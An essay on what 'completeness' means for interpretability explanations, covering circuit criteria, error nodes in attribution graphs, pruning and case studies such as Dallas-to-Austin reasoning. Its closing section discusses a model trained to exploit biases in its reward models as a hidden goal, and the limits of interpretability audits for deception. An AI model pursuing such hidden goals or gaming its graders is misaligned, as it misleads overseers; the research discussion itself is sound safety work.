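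Interpretability researchers use "completeness" in two technical senses. One is the graph completeness score, the share of the inputs to influential nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The other applies to circuits, small sets of components that researchers identify in the original model as responsible for a task.

Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the circuit criterion in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They measured performance $F$ as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. For the whole model $M$, this difference averaged 3.56. When they disabled everything outside their circuit $C$, it changed by only 0.46, or 13%. They call this faithfulness, which here means only that the circuit performs about as well as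 the model.

The researchers did not consider good performance sufficient for a complete explanation, because some of the heads that copy the right name have backups. When the researchers disabled the main heads, the backups took over. A circuit without the backups could perform well on every sentence and still omit parts the model is able to use.

An artificial example makes the problem clear. A model has two parallel paths, A and B, and gives the right answer if either works. A circuit containing only A does as well as the model, so it is faithful. Now disable A in both. The model still succeeds by means of B, while the circuit has nothing left. Wang and colleagues therefore require the circuit and the model to perform alike after researchers remove the same parts from both:

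$$|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C.$$

Here $K$ is any selection of the circuit's components, and $M \setminus K$ is the model without them. Faithfulness is the special case in which $K$ is empty. The circuit has 26 attention heads, which gives about 67 million possible selections, so in practice researchers test a sample. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the test as removing components at random. It also lists a companion criterion, minimality, which requires every part of the circuit to be necessary. Completeness and minimality together come fairly close to Craver's "all and only".

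However, *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that researchers can sometimes make an incomplete circuit meet this criterion by removing components from it. Suppose components A and V each raise performance by 1 and W lowers it by 1, so the whole model scores 1. The circuit {A, V} scores 2 and fails the test. Removing V leaves {A}, which scores 1, like the model. If researchers then disable A in both the model and the circuit, both score 0. So {A} counts as complete although it omits V and W, which are active but cancel each other out. By Salmon's standard, V is relevant to why the model scored 1 rather than 0, since without V it would have scored 0.

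The result also depends on how researchers disable a component. *Interpretability in the Wild* replaced a head's output with its average over sentences of the same form with unrelated names. That average still contains whatever the sentences have in common, including signs that a name should come next. The circuit can therefore help to explain why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John", but it may omit what made the model write a name at all. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* calls the correct circuit for a set of prompts undefined, because the method of removal determines the task the circuit has to perform. It also reports that the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* is much less faithful under more precise tests than the original figures suggest. Craver and Kaplan's account makes this dependence on method less surprising, because parts are relevant only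 relative to a chosen contrast, and choosing a replacement value is a way of choosing that contrast.

| | What it assesses | What counts as a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Salmon-completeness | A description, for a given contrast | A relevant factor that the description omits |
| Graph completeness score | The inputs to nodes in one graph | Input from error nodes |
| Circuit criterion | A set of components, for a task | A difference between circuit and model after the same removals |

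These criteria for completeness can easily disagree. Suppose a backup head does nothing on a particular sentence because the main heads are working. A Salmon-complete description of that case can leave the backup head out, because it makes no difference to why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John". The circuit criterion still requires it, because it matters once the main heads are removed. An attribution graph with frozen attention could omit both the backup head and why the main heads attend to "Mary", and still score 1 for completeness. Describing a graph as "95% complete" therefore gives information only about its error nodes.

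The circuit criterion is the better of the two technical measures for finding missing parts, because it involves the original model. It can be adapted to attribution graphs by removing the same features' contributions from the original model and from the local replacement model. The error terms make the two models match when nothing is removed. Removing features tests the explanation, because the original's residuals can change while the stored errors stay fixed. Ameisen and colleagues made a similar comparison, applying the same changes to both models, and found a mismatch that was already considerable after one layer. This mismatch is better evidence of incompleteness than either graph score.

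## Leaving out by choice and leaving out from ignorance

An explanation abstracts from a detail if it omits the detail and someone has good reason to think the detail is irrelevant to the question. If nobody knows whether an omitted detail is relevant, the omission is a gap. People can't tell the two apart by looking at a diagram. A biologist may have left zinc out of a drawing of a cell because she found that it makes no difference, or because nobody has tested whether it does.

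A deliberate omission is not always an abstraction. To keep an explanation short, people often leave out details they know are relevant. The result is easier to follow but answers fewer questions.

### Defences of abstraction

Craver called Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the action potential a sketch because it lacked the molecules that change the membrane's permeability. Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014), argues that Hodgkin and Huxley left these molecules out deliberately. On this reading, the model explains the whole cell's behaviour as the product of many small events.

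A calculation shows why such a model can ignore the individual events. Suppose a patch of membrane has 10,000 sodium channels, and each is open with probability 0.2, independently of the others. On average 2,000 channels are open, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 40.$$

The total current therefore typically varies by only about 2%, whichever channels are open. Listing the open channels would add 2,000 facts but explain almost nothing more about the current.

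This is a good reason to leave out the individual channels, but not to leave out why the probability changes with the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley left that out because they did not know it, and they denied that their equations explained the action potential. Levy and Craver may both be right about different omissions from the same model.

Levy and Bechtel, in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms*, defend another kind of omission. They argue that scientists can sometimes use tools such as graph theory to explain how a mechanism behaves from its pattern of causal connections, without the specifics of its parts. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz's study of epidemics, which Krickel and colleagues describe, does this. Most people's contacts know one another, which should slow a disease down. But a few long-range contacts, no matter who has them, are enough to make the chain between any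 two people short, so the disease spreads quickly.

Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2016 that abstraction is an inherent part of mechanistic explanation. Even an ideally complete explanation of a general phenomenon leaves out details that vary between the mechanisms producing it.

These defences do not settle how much to leave out. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, points out that an atomic description of a nerve cell can be true, causal and mechanistic, yet no textbook uses one. Mechanists believe that an explanation improves when it replaces a black box with parts. By the same reasoning, it should improve again when it replaces those parts with their own parts, and so on down to physics. Mechanists who want to stop earlier need to say what they gain by stopping, or at least why they lose nothing. Otherwise a critic can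 reply that the atomic description is best and that human minds are too weak to grasp it.

### When an omission adds information

Bradley argues in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* that leaving out detail improves an explanation only when doing so adds information. Leaving out detail can add information because an explanation has both a base, which states the conditions, and a link, which connects the conditions to the outcome.

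Suppose Bob's cough annoys the conductor at a concert, and anyone else's cough would have done the same. "Bob coughed" is a more informative base than "someone coughed". But the link is more informative without Bob, because "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" covers Bob and everyone else. Bradley therefore keeps Bob in the base and removes him from the link.

Leaving out detail can make an explanation more informative. For example, "substances in the cyano group cause death" is more informative than "cyanide causes death" because it covers more substances. But replacing a detail with a functional term usually makes an explanation less informative. "Poisons cause death" is less informative if "poison" only means something that disturbs organisms. Craver's filler terms are like "poison" in this respect.

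Bradley holds that more information always improves an explanation, which seems wrong for the base. The colour of Bob's tie is information, but it does nothing to explain the conductor's mood. Craver and Kaplan's view, that only relevant details add explanatory force, handles this case better. Bradley's point about links doesn't depend on it, however, and it applies directly to error nodes. Researchers could use either of these links to explain the acronym "DAG":

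- If these features are active and the errors have these values, the model writes "DAG".
- If these features are active, the model writes "DAG", whatever values the errors take within their normal range.

The link that ignores the errors is much more informative. If it were true, omitting the errors from the link would be a real abstraction and would improve the explanation. But nobody has shown that it is true of the acronym graph, and anyone who deleted the error nodes from the diagram would be asserting it without evidence.

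### The substitution test

Krickel and colleagues argue that if explanations based on a network's structure were mechanism sketches, as Carlos Zednik has proposed, then terms for that structure would be filler terms, and replacing them with details about particular connections would improve the explanation. Their argument suggests a general test, in which a term is a filler if replacing it with detail would improve the explanation and an abstraction otherwise.

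Their example is a 2017 study of Alzheimer's disease by Yu and colleagues, who recorded brain activity and represented each person's brain as a network of 90 regions, with a separate layer of connections for each of five frequency bands. A region's "multilayer centrality" measured how well connected it was across all the layers. In the patients, the regions that are most central in healthy people were the most disrupted, and patients with lower centrality in these regions had poorer cognitive scores.

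Krickel and colleagues take a decrease in centrality as an answer to why some patients have cognitive deficits and others do not. Listing every connection in every patient's network would not improve this answer, because the connections differ from patient to patient, while the patients with deficits share the decrease in centrality. By contrast, one of Bradley's examples is a building that collapsed because it was "structurally unsound". Replacing these words with a description of the tension that cracked the keystone improves the explanation.

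The Alzheimer's explanation may be incomplete. Krickel and colleagues note that the evidence is only correlational so far and that the size of the decrease may also matter. An explanation can contain genuine abstractions and still be a sketch. The result of the test also depends on what question is asked. If someone asks why a particular patient forgets names but can still do arithmetic, the individual connections may well be relevant.

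The test works only with a suitable replacement. If researchers replaced the word "error" with the thousands of numbers in the error vector, few readers would understand the output any better, but that would not make the error an abstraction. Similarly, a list of the atoms in a sodium channel would not have helped physiologists in the 1960s much, even though the word "channel" left out something they needed to know.

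### Grouped features

The "Digital" group in the acronym graph passes the test for most purposes. Its three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so listing them separately would not help explain why the model wrote "DAG" rather than "TAG".

Other questions do depend on which features are in each group, such as why suppressing one group has a larger effect than suppressing another. The group that promotes D as the first letter contains six features, while the group that promotes A as the second contains only one. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the single A feature, the output hardly changed, and they had to make the intervention five times as strong to see an effect. They attribute this partly to the group's size.

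The features in a group can also be quite mixed. In a graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. The label is fine here because the prompt has nothing to do with synergy, but it would be misleading elsewhere.

Successful interventions on a group of features don't show that the group's boundaries are right. Franklin-Hall imagines dividing a nerve cell into four arbitrary quarters. Changing any quarter can change what the cell does, and activating the cell changes every quarter, so the quarters pass Craver's test for the components of a mechanism. Yet no biologist would explain the cell this way. In the same way, suppressing a group of features shows that something in the group matters, but other groupings might have passed the same test.

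Ameisen and colleagues also leave some features out of their simplified diagrams because they find them necessary but "boring". On addition prompts, for instance, they omit features that indicate a maths problem. These features are probably irrelevant to why the model answered 95 rather than 98, but they may be crucial to why it answered with a number at all. The researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the output the diagrams account for.

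### Pruned nodes

Pruning ranks the nodes of a graph by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total. Ameisen and colleagues give four versions of the graph for another invented acronym, that of the International Advanced Security Group. They count input from pruned nodes as if it came from errors, so completeness falls as the graph gets smaller:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness | Completeness lost per node removed |
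|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.0004 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.0016 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.0043 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 removes 89% of them and lowers completeness by a third. Removing the first 99 nodes lowers completeness very little. In the last step, it falls about ten times as much per node as it did for the first 99, because the least influential nodes have already been removed.

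Pruning is useful because a reader can study 27 nodes in an afternoon but would struggle with 236. Nodes with low influence can still matter, though, because many small contributions can add up, and influence on the output as a whole is a poor guide to what decided between two particular words. Ameisen and colleagues tested the influence measure by removing every feature in turn on 20 prompts. Influence predicted the effect on the model's output better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. This supports pruning as a rough filter but doesn't show that any particular pruned node is irrelevant.

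Pruning therefore often leaves out relevant detail to keep the graph small. Researchers can put this detail back, unlike the contents of an error node. In the largest version of the graph, 13% of the inputs to influential nodes are missing, compared with 42% in the smallest. Most of the difference comes from features that the researchers have already identified and could restore by changing a setting. A pruned graph's completeness score combines both kinds of omission, so a score of 0.58 could belong to a heavily pruned good graph or an unpruned poor one.

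### Smaller errors, narrower features

Researchers can reduce the errors by training transcoders with more features, but this tends to make each feature more specific, a problem known as feature splitting. For example, no single feature covers all twelve "during" prompts.

In terms of Bradley's distinction, a larger transcoder gives a more informative base, because it identifies more of what was active on the prompt, but it can give less informative links. For example, a small transcoder might have one feature that is active on all twelve prompts, while a large one has four features that are each active on three. A link from the general feature covers all twelve prompts, but a link from one of the specific features covers only three. Someone who studied a single prompt with the large transcoder would see a smaller error but learn less about how the model produces "during" than with the small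 one.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a general one. Ameisen and colleagues mention a possible feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. The exceptions probably reflect how the dictionary divides cases among its features more than how the model represents cities.

The substitution test gives a mixed result here. Replacing part of an error with a new feature improves the explanation if the feature reveals something the graph lacked. But if the replacement only swaps a general feature for several narrow ones, the error may shrink while the explanation gets worse. Ameisen and colleagues point out that smaller transcoders might have more suitable features but would capture less of the computation. At present they regroup the narrow features by hand, which is slow and probably loses information.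 They expect a lasting solution to need features at several levels of generality. Several groups have proposed "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which may help.

### Explaining only a difference

Another way to avoid large errors is to explain less. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* compares a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering, with the base model that its developers trained it from. The researchers keep the base model's MLPs and train a small transcoder $T$ at each layer to supply the difference:

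$$\text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x).$$

The difference between the base model's MLPs and the reasoning model's is much easier to reproduce than a whole MLP. The transcoders that reproduce this difference, called adapters, average between 0.1 and 10 active features per token, depending on the version, compared with 20 to 200 for ordinary transcoders. On text written by a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, the base model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 39.2% of the time. When the reasoning model was given the base model's MLPs, its most likely next token differed from the original's 28.5% of the time. Adding adapters reduced this to between 13.6% and 9.2%, depending on how many features were active.

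The researchers used the adapters to study hesitation. In one example, the adapted model had correctly worked out that the answer to a competition problem was 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". In the graph, "Wait" came mainly from features that promote hesitation words and features active on the prompt's formatting. The graph contained no meaningful contribution from the "70" and no adapter features that check the answer.

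They then removed all the features of these two types, about 5,600, or 2.5% of the total. The frequency of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens, and responses became about half as long. Adding both types to a model without the other adapter features brought the frequency back to 5.5, while adding either type alone raised it much less. This is unusually strong evidence that a small set of features controls a behaviour.

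The graphs leave out the base model's computation, which the researchers say they "abstract away". Whether this counts as abstraction depends on the question being asked. For example, computation that the two models share can't by itself explain why the reasoning model hesitates so much more than the base model. The researchers also found that changes outside the MLPs were not enough to produce the reasoning behaviour, though they may contribute to it.

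Leaving out the base model's computation is a gap if someone asks why the model hesitated at this point rather than a sentence earlier. That computation may be what matters here, because the hesitation features get much of their input from it, and the researchers acknowledge that the base model's MLPs may already do some kind of checking.

The graphs have no error nodes because they explain the adapted model's response. This changes the subject of the explanation rather than abstracting from it. The adapted model still differs from the reasoning model, and nobody has shown that the difference is irrelevant to the reasoning model's hesitation. Researchers could avoid error nodes with any imperfect copy by explaining only the copy's response.

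Studying the adapted model in place of the reasoning model can be useful if the findings carry over. To test this, the researchers subtracted the effect of the hesitation features from the reasoning model, at half strength because full strength made its output incoherent. Its responses became shorter, and its accuracy fell slightly more than the adapted model's had. These features therefore reflect something real in the reasoning model. But the result concerns average behaviour, so it doesn't show that any particular "Wait" in the reasoning model arose in the way the graph describes.

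### What would show that an error is irrelevant

The defences of abstraction do not yet cover error nodes. Levy's defence works when many small, independent events average out, but nobody has shown that the errors in a graph average out, and the errors of sparse autoencoders are too structured to treat as independent fluctuations. Levy and Bechtel's defence allows scientists to ignore the parts as long as they keep the pattern of connections, but an attribution graph omits the connections into an error node. Until someone shows that an error is irrelevant to the question, omitting its contents leaves a gap in the explanation.

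A small share of influence would not be enough to show this, since a small error can decide between two words. A better test than removing the error would be to replace it with one that the model produces on a similar prompt with a different answer. If the error were removed, the model might fail simply because it received an unusual input.

Suppose the question is why the model wrote "DAG" rather than "DAC". Researchers could change "Group" to "Council" in the prompt, check that the model now writes "DAC", and record the residual $e'$ at every layer and position. They would then run the original model on the "Group" prompt, but replace each MLP's output with

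$$\text{TC}(x) + e',$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output on the input the MLP now receives. The features would still come from the "Group" prompt, apart from any changes the new errors cause, and only the errors would come from the "Council" prompt. The quantity to measure is the difference between the two logits,

$$D = \text{logit}(\text{DAG}) - \text{logit}(\text{DAC}).$$

If $D$ is 3.0 with the original errors and 2.9 with the new ones, the errors contribute almost nothing to the choice between the words. If $D$ falls to −0.5, the errors contain information about the last word of the name, and a graph that leaves that information unexplained has a serious gap.

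Researchers would need to repeat the test with many prompts, since one replacement error might happen to resemble the original. They should also let attention respond, because an error may affect the output only by changing where a head attends. They should replace errors separately as well as all together, in case two cancel out. If $D$ hardly changed in any of these tests, they could reasonably leave the errors out of their answer to this question. To explain why the model wrote "DAG" rather than "TAG", they would need to rerun the test with "Digital" changed to a word that begins with T.

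## When a sketch with a large residual still explains

How well an attribution graph answers a question depends on whether the residual bears on that question, so a graph can answer well despite a large residual or badly despite a small one. A total such as the graph completeness score gives little information about whether the residual is relevant.

### Equal residuals, different answers

Suppose a model gives answer A a logit of 10, with 6 points from features and 4 from error nodes. Its closest rival, B, has a logit of 6.8. Errors make up 40% of A's logit, which may seem too much for the graph to explain anything. But someone who asks why the model chose A rather than B wants to know about A's lead of 3.2 points. If $F$ is the contribution of features to a logit and $E$ the contribution of errors, the lead is

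$$(F_A - F_B) + (E_A - E_B).$$

How much of it comes from errors depends on how B got its 6.8 points:

| B's logit | Lead from features | Lead from errors | Errors' share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 from features, 3.8 from errors | 3.0 | 0.2 | 6% |
| 5.8 from features, 1 from errors | 0.2 | 3.0 | 94% |

Errors make up 40% of A's logit, however much they add to B's. If they add 3.8 to B's, they promote both answers about equally, and the features account for nearly all of A's lead. If they add only 1, the features barely distinguish the two answers, and the graph leaves the choice unexplained.

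The lead is also the better quantity to explain because a model's probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Adding 5 points to every logit would leave the model's output unchanged but lower the errors' share of A's logit from 40% to 27%. A lead of 3.2 makes A about 25 times as probable as B. Without the errors' direct contributions, A would still be 20 times as probable as B if features supply most of the lead, but only 1.2 times as probable if errors do.

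Errors can also reduce the answer's lead. If B gets 1 point from features and 5.8 from errors, the features give A a lead of 5 and the errors reduce it to 3.2. The graph then explains why A won but not why its lead isn't larger. The errors' share of the lead would be −56%, so reporting their contribution in logits is clearer.

Features can also affect a choice more than their share of influence suggests. One example is the features for planned words such as "accountant" in Hanna and Ameisen's study of "a" and "an". When a model wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the activity of these features by five made "an" much more likely, while doing the same to random features did not help.

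### Errors that act through features

The table counts only what error nodes add directly to the logits, but errors also feed features that affect the logits. Suppose a single feature supplies the 3 points that favour A, and 30% of that feature's input comes from errors. If its activity is proportional to its input, 0.9 of the 3 points come from errors. With the 0.2 points that errors supply directly, they account for 1.1 of the 3.2 points, or 34% instead of 6%.

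Thresholds can make the difference even larger. If the feature's total input is 1.0 and it activates only above 0.8, removing the errors lowers its input to 0.7 and switches it off. A's whole lead then disappears, even though the errors directly supply only 6% of it.

Indirect effects of this kind can be large. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features for the planned word but froze all the other features, the boost affected the choice of article much less. Without the freeze, most of the boost's effect had evidently passed through those other features, and there is no reason to think errors are different.

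The errors can be necessary for the lead without explaining it. They might supply 0.3 of the feature's input on every similar prompt, including those that the model answers with B. They would then be a background condition, like the oxygen in a room where a fire starts, and would not explain why this prompt led to A. Researchers can check by swapping in the errors from a similar prompt that the model answers with B, as in the proposed test with "Group" and "Council". In the example, if the new errors supply only 0.05, the feature switches off, and the original errors do help to explain the choice.

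### Four conditions

A graph with a large residual can still explain why a model gave one answer rather than another if it meets four conditions:

1. The residual barely differs across the contrast, counting its effects through features as well as its direct ones.
2. Interventions on the named features have the predicted effects in the original model.
3. The traced path has no break at the step the question is about.
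4. The claim is no wider than the test.

Each of these rules out a failure that the others allow. A graph can pass intervention tests and still fail because of its residual. Suppose suppressing the features for "Group" lowers the logit of "DAG" by 2.0 and that of "DAC" by 1.9. The features help to produce "DAG" but barely favour it over "DAC", so the reason for the choice must lie elsewhere, possibly in the errors.

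Interventions must be done in the original model because a graph can be consistent with the copy and still be wrong about the original. Mazur and colleagues give this reason for switching off features in the original image model after checking that their graphs' sums were correct. They acknowledge that their sample of 86 targets is not fully independent, because the targets came from their own case studies.

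A successful intervention is weaker evidence if it only confirms a direct effect between features, since those effects are nearly guaranteed. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. A prediction is also more convincing if it covers what should stay the same, and if random interventions of the same strength do not have the same effect.

A path can break when the transcoder lacks one feature in a chain, which Ameisen and colleagues call "chain-breaking". Where the path breaks matters more than whether it breaks. Suppose a path runs from a word to a concept and from the concept to the answer, and error nodes supply most of the concept's input. The graph can still explain how the concept leads to the answer, but not how the model arrived at the concept. Frozen attention can also break a path, without any error node to mark the break. The "Aunt Sally" graph might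 well meet the other conditions, but it shows nothing at the step most people would ask about.

An experiment on one prompt supports a claim only about that prompt, and if it tests a group of features, the claim applies to the group as a whole rather than to each feature in it. Evidence that a path contributes to an answer doesn't show that it is the only path, or the main one.

A graph that meets all four conditions is still a sketch, since it may omit relevant factors and need not be Salmon-complete. The condition on the residual is also a matter of degree. If errors supply a third of an answer's lead, researchers can still say that the features explain the other two thirds.

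### The capital of Texas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Haiku might have first worked out that the state is Texas, as a person probably would, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the features that promote capitals both lead to features that promote "Austin".

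The researchers chose their labels and groups before they tested them. When they suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku itself, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the "say a capital" features and hardly changed the Texas features. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. These results match the graph in both what changed and what did not, which would be unlikely to happen by luck.

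They then drew a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found features for California where the Texas features had been. Swapping these in for the Texas features on the Dallas prompt produced the answer "Sacramento". This is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step, because we would not expect this result if the model had only memorized a link from Dallas to Austin.

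The swap also gives some indirect evidence about the residual. In the layers where the researchers intervened, they changed the MLP outputs only by the swapped features' contributions, so the errors there kept their values from the Dallas prompt. If those errors had favoured Austin strongly enough, the swap would have failed.

This puts a rough limit on how much they could have mattered. Suppose the Texas features contribute $F$ to Austin's lead over Sacramento and the errors contribute $E$. Suppose also that the California features favour Sacramento by $F$ at their normal strength, and by $kF$ at $k$ times that strength. The answer changes only if $E < kF$, which means that

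$$\frac{E}{F + E} < \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

If the California features worked at normal strength, the errors supplied less than half of the original lead. If the features needed three times their normal strength, we can say only that the errors supplied less than three quarters. Ameisen and colleagues say they often had to activate added features well above their typical level, so the limit may be quite loose. Swaps to places outside the United States sometimes needed more strength than swaps between states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for those places fit less naturally into the circuit, but errors that favour US states would also explain the difference. The condition on the residual is therefore the least certain of the four in this case.

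The path is unbroken for the question of whether Haiku worked out the state before the capital, but it doesn't show how the final word of the prompt came to draw on information about Dallas, because the graph takes attention as given. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) fills in this part for a different model, Gemma-2 2B. It reports that an attention head in layer 16 brings information about "capital" to the word "is". The MLP in layer 17 then adds a feature that causes a head in layer 18 to attend to geographic associations at "Dallas". Haiku may do something similar, but the two models differ so much in size that the details may differ too.

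Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they admit that this is hard to quantify. They also say that their published examples are success cases. A graph for a new prompt is therefore more likely than not to fall short of that standard. The estimate does little to weaken the Dallas result, which concerns one prompt, because the researchers tried to run their interventions only after choosing the case, and a graph that merely happened to look neat would probably have failed those tests.

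Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested the intermediate step more widely. They wrote 100 prompts of the same type for Gemma-2 2B, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, sorted the features in each graph into groups based on their descriptions. It found a group for the state or country in 97 graphs. The researchers checked the other three by hand and found suitable features in two.

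These graphs were pruned heavily to keep only the most influential nodes, which together made up 40% of the total influence. The intermediate step still appeared in 99 of the 100 graphs. This is good evidence that a graph can leave out most of the influence and still contain what is needed to answer a particular question.

GPT-5 mini might have interpreted the features as representing the state because it saw the prompt and the model's most likely answers along with the feature descriptions. The interventions make this less of a concern, since suppressing a group lowered the probability of the correct capital and doubling the group's activity raised it, even on prompts that Gemma had initially got wrong.

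All these graphs used transcoders, which could in principle have created the intermediate step. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this risk by tracing the circuit in the raw neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons are part of the original model, so nothing has to be reconstructed and there is no error term. The study found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and changing the activity of such sets changed the model's answer. Biologists became confident in ion channels when methods with different weaknesses agreed. The same reasoning applies here, although the studies cover three different models.

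So the claim that Haiku worked out the state as a step toward answering "Austin" is well supported, and language models probably do this on many questions of the same form. The evidence does not extend to two-step reasoning in general.

### A refusal nobody could trace

The analysis of the disguised harmful request was much less successful, because error nodes kept Ameisen and colleagues from tracing what had activated the refusal-related features.

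The refusal-related features in their graph are still a reasonable answer to the narrow question of what promoted a refusal at the moment Haiku began to write, and suppressing them would be a simple test. But most people would want to know what in the request set off the refusal. The path breaks at that step, and the disguised words have no named features for researchers to intervene on.

The residual probably also differs between a request Haiku refuses and one it accepts. If someone disguised a harmless request in the same way, the two prompts would differ only in the disguised words, which the graph represents almost entirely with error nodes. Whatever led Haiku to refuse one and accept the other would have to start with those words. If the same errors had been on an unimportant introductory sentence, the graph might have explained the refusal quite well.

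Two how-possibly models could complete the story, and the graph does not support one over the other. On ordinary requests, Lindsey and colleagues found general "harmful request" features that collect input from features for particular kinds of harm. The same thing may have happened here, with the transcoder missing the more specific features. Or Haiku may have refused because the scrambling itself looked like an attempt to get around its safeguards.

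To learn more, researchers could first send the harmless request in the same disguise. If Haiku refuses that too, the disguise alone may be enough to trigger the refusal. If it complies, they could rerun the harmful prompt, replacing its errors on the disguised words with those from the harmless prompt. If the refusal-related features then became inactive, the original errors must have contained whatever activated them, though the researchers still couldn't say what it was.

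### Presence and absence

A residual affects some claims much more than others. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a particular mechanism operates in a particular context. Once interventions have confirmed such a mechanism, a large residual is no reason to doubt it, because any other mechanisms in the residual would not show that this one is absent.

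An attribution graph with error nodes cannot, however, show that nothing else is at work, because any unexplained part of the computation could contain another mechanism. Besides the route through Texas, the Dallas graph contains direct positive edges from Dallas features to Austin features, so Haiku seems to work out the state and use a shortcut at the same time. If the graph had shown no shortcut, researchers still could not have ruled one out, since it could run through the error nodes.

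Claims about the main mechanism fall in between. If A leads B by 3.2 points, features supply most of the lead as long as errors account for less than 1.6 points. In the example where errors supplied 1.1 points, directly and through features, we can still claim that features supplied most of the lead, but not that errors played no part in the choice.

The absence of a feature from a graph is especially weak evidence that the model didn't use the corresponding concept. When Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues sometimes found features for the final word, such as "rabbit", active before the line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku end the line with "habit" instead, so it had evidently planned ahead. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems. They point out that Haiku may not always plan, or that the transcoder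 may lack features for some of the planned words.

Hanna and Ameisen had a better way to support a claim of this kind. They tested whether Qwen-3 models completing couplets choose the words of the second line to lead up to the rhyme, which they call backward planning. They intervened on the models instead of relying on the absence of backward planning from their graphs. At the end of the first line, they turned down the features for the original rhyme and turned up those for another, then let the model write the second line. The larger models switched to the new rhyme fairly often, about 40% of the time at best.

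They then removed the last word of each new line and asked the model to supply it, still steering it toward the new rhyme. For comparison, they did the same with the line the model had written without steering. If the model had built the new line around the new rhyme, it should have found the rhyme more easily from that line than from the unsteered one. It did about equally well with both, which suggests little backward planning.

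This conclusion doesn't require a complete graph, because it rests on what the models wrote. But the researchers' rule for identifying rhyme features missed a fair number of them, so the models could still have planned with features that nobody steered, or with something in the residual. It is fair to say the researchers found little planning rather than none, since they also saw signs of planning over short phrases in the largest model they steered, such as a feature for "night" before it wrote "in the night".

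Researchers can also test directly whether the rest of a model could do a task without the circuit they have found. Arora and colleagues disable the circuit $C$ in the model $M$ and calculate

$$\frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is again the model's preference for the right verb form, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value with every component of the type under study disabled. They call this completeness as well, although the best score is 0, meaning that the rest of the model contributes nothing by itself. On simple sentences such as "The parents are", circuits of about 200 MLP neurons scored close to 0. The same circuits preserved nearly all of the model's preference when the researchers set every other neuron to its average value.

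Together these results make it unlikely that other MLP neurons do much to distinguish singular from plural in sentences of this kind. This claim is possible because every neuron is either in the circuit or outside it, with no residual. It is also very narrow, because it covers one choice between two words and the average values preserve whatever the sentences have in common.

### What this means for safety claims

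People who want to know whether a model is safe make claims that a mechanism is present ("this model has a hidden goal") and claims that one is absent ("this model has no hidden goal").

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that developers had trained to exploit biases in the programs that score its answers, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. When someone asked for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for these biases promoted that answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". This is good evidence that the hidden goal affected the answer, whatever the residual contained. But other paths promoted "Chocolate" more strongly, so the goal was not the main cause. The researchers also knew about the goal in advance, which must have made it easier to find.

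When researchers search and find nothing, the result depends on how likely they were to find a dangerous mechanism if there was one. Call this probability $d$. If the probability of such a mechanism was $p$ before the search, and the search never raises a false alarm, it is afterwards

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%. If the method finds a quarter of dangerous mechanisms, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability only to 7.7%. If it finds 95% of them, the probability falls to about 0.6%. But if even the weaker method found a dangerous mechanism and interventions confirmed it, we could be almost certain that one exists.

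Nobody knows $d$ for attribution graphs, and the estimate that the graphs give insight into a quarter of prompts does not measure it. $d$ may well be lowest on unusual prompts, because transcoders do badly on them. Those are also the prompts where it matters most, since a model that behaves well in ordinary conversations is most likely to misbehave in unusual ones.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues were optimistic that their method could lead to audits for deception and hidden goals, but warned against exaggerating how ready it was. They thought the method was very likely to miss computation that matters for safety, and called the gaps in their understanding "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that powerful models are aligned and controllable. They would count a failure to find problems as only very modest evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough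 to use.

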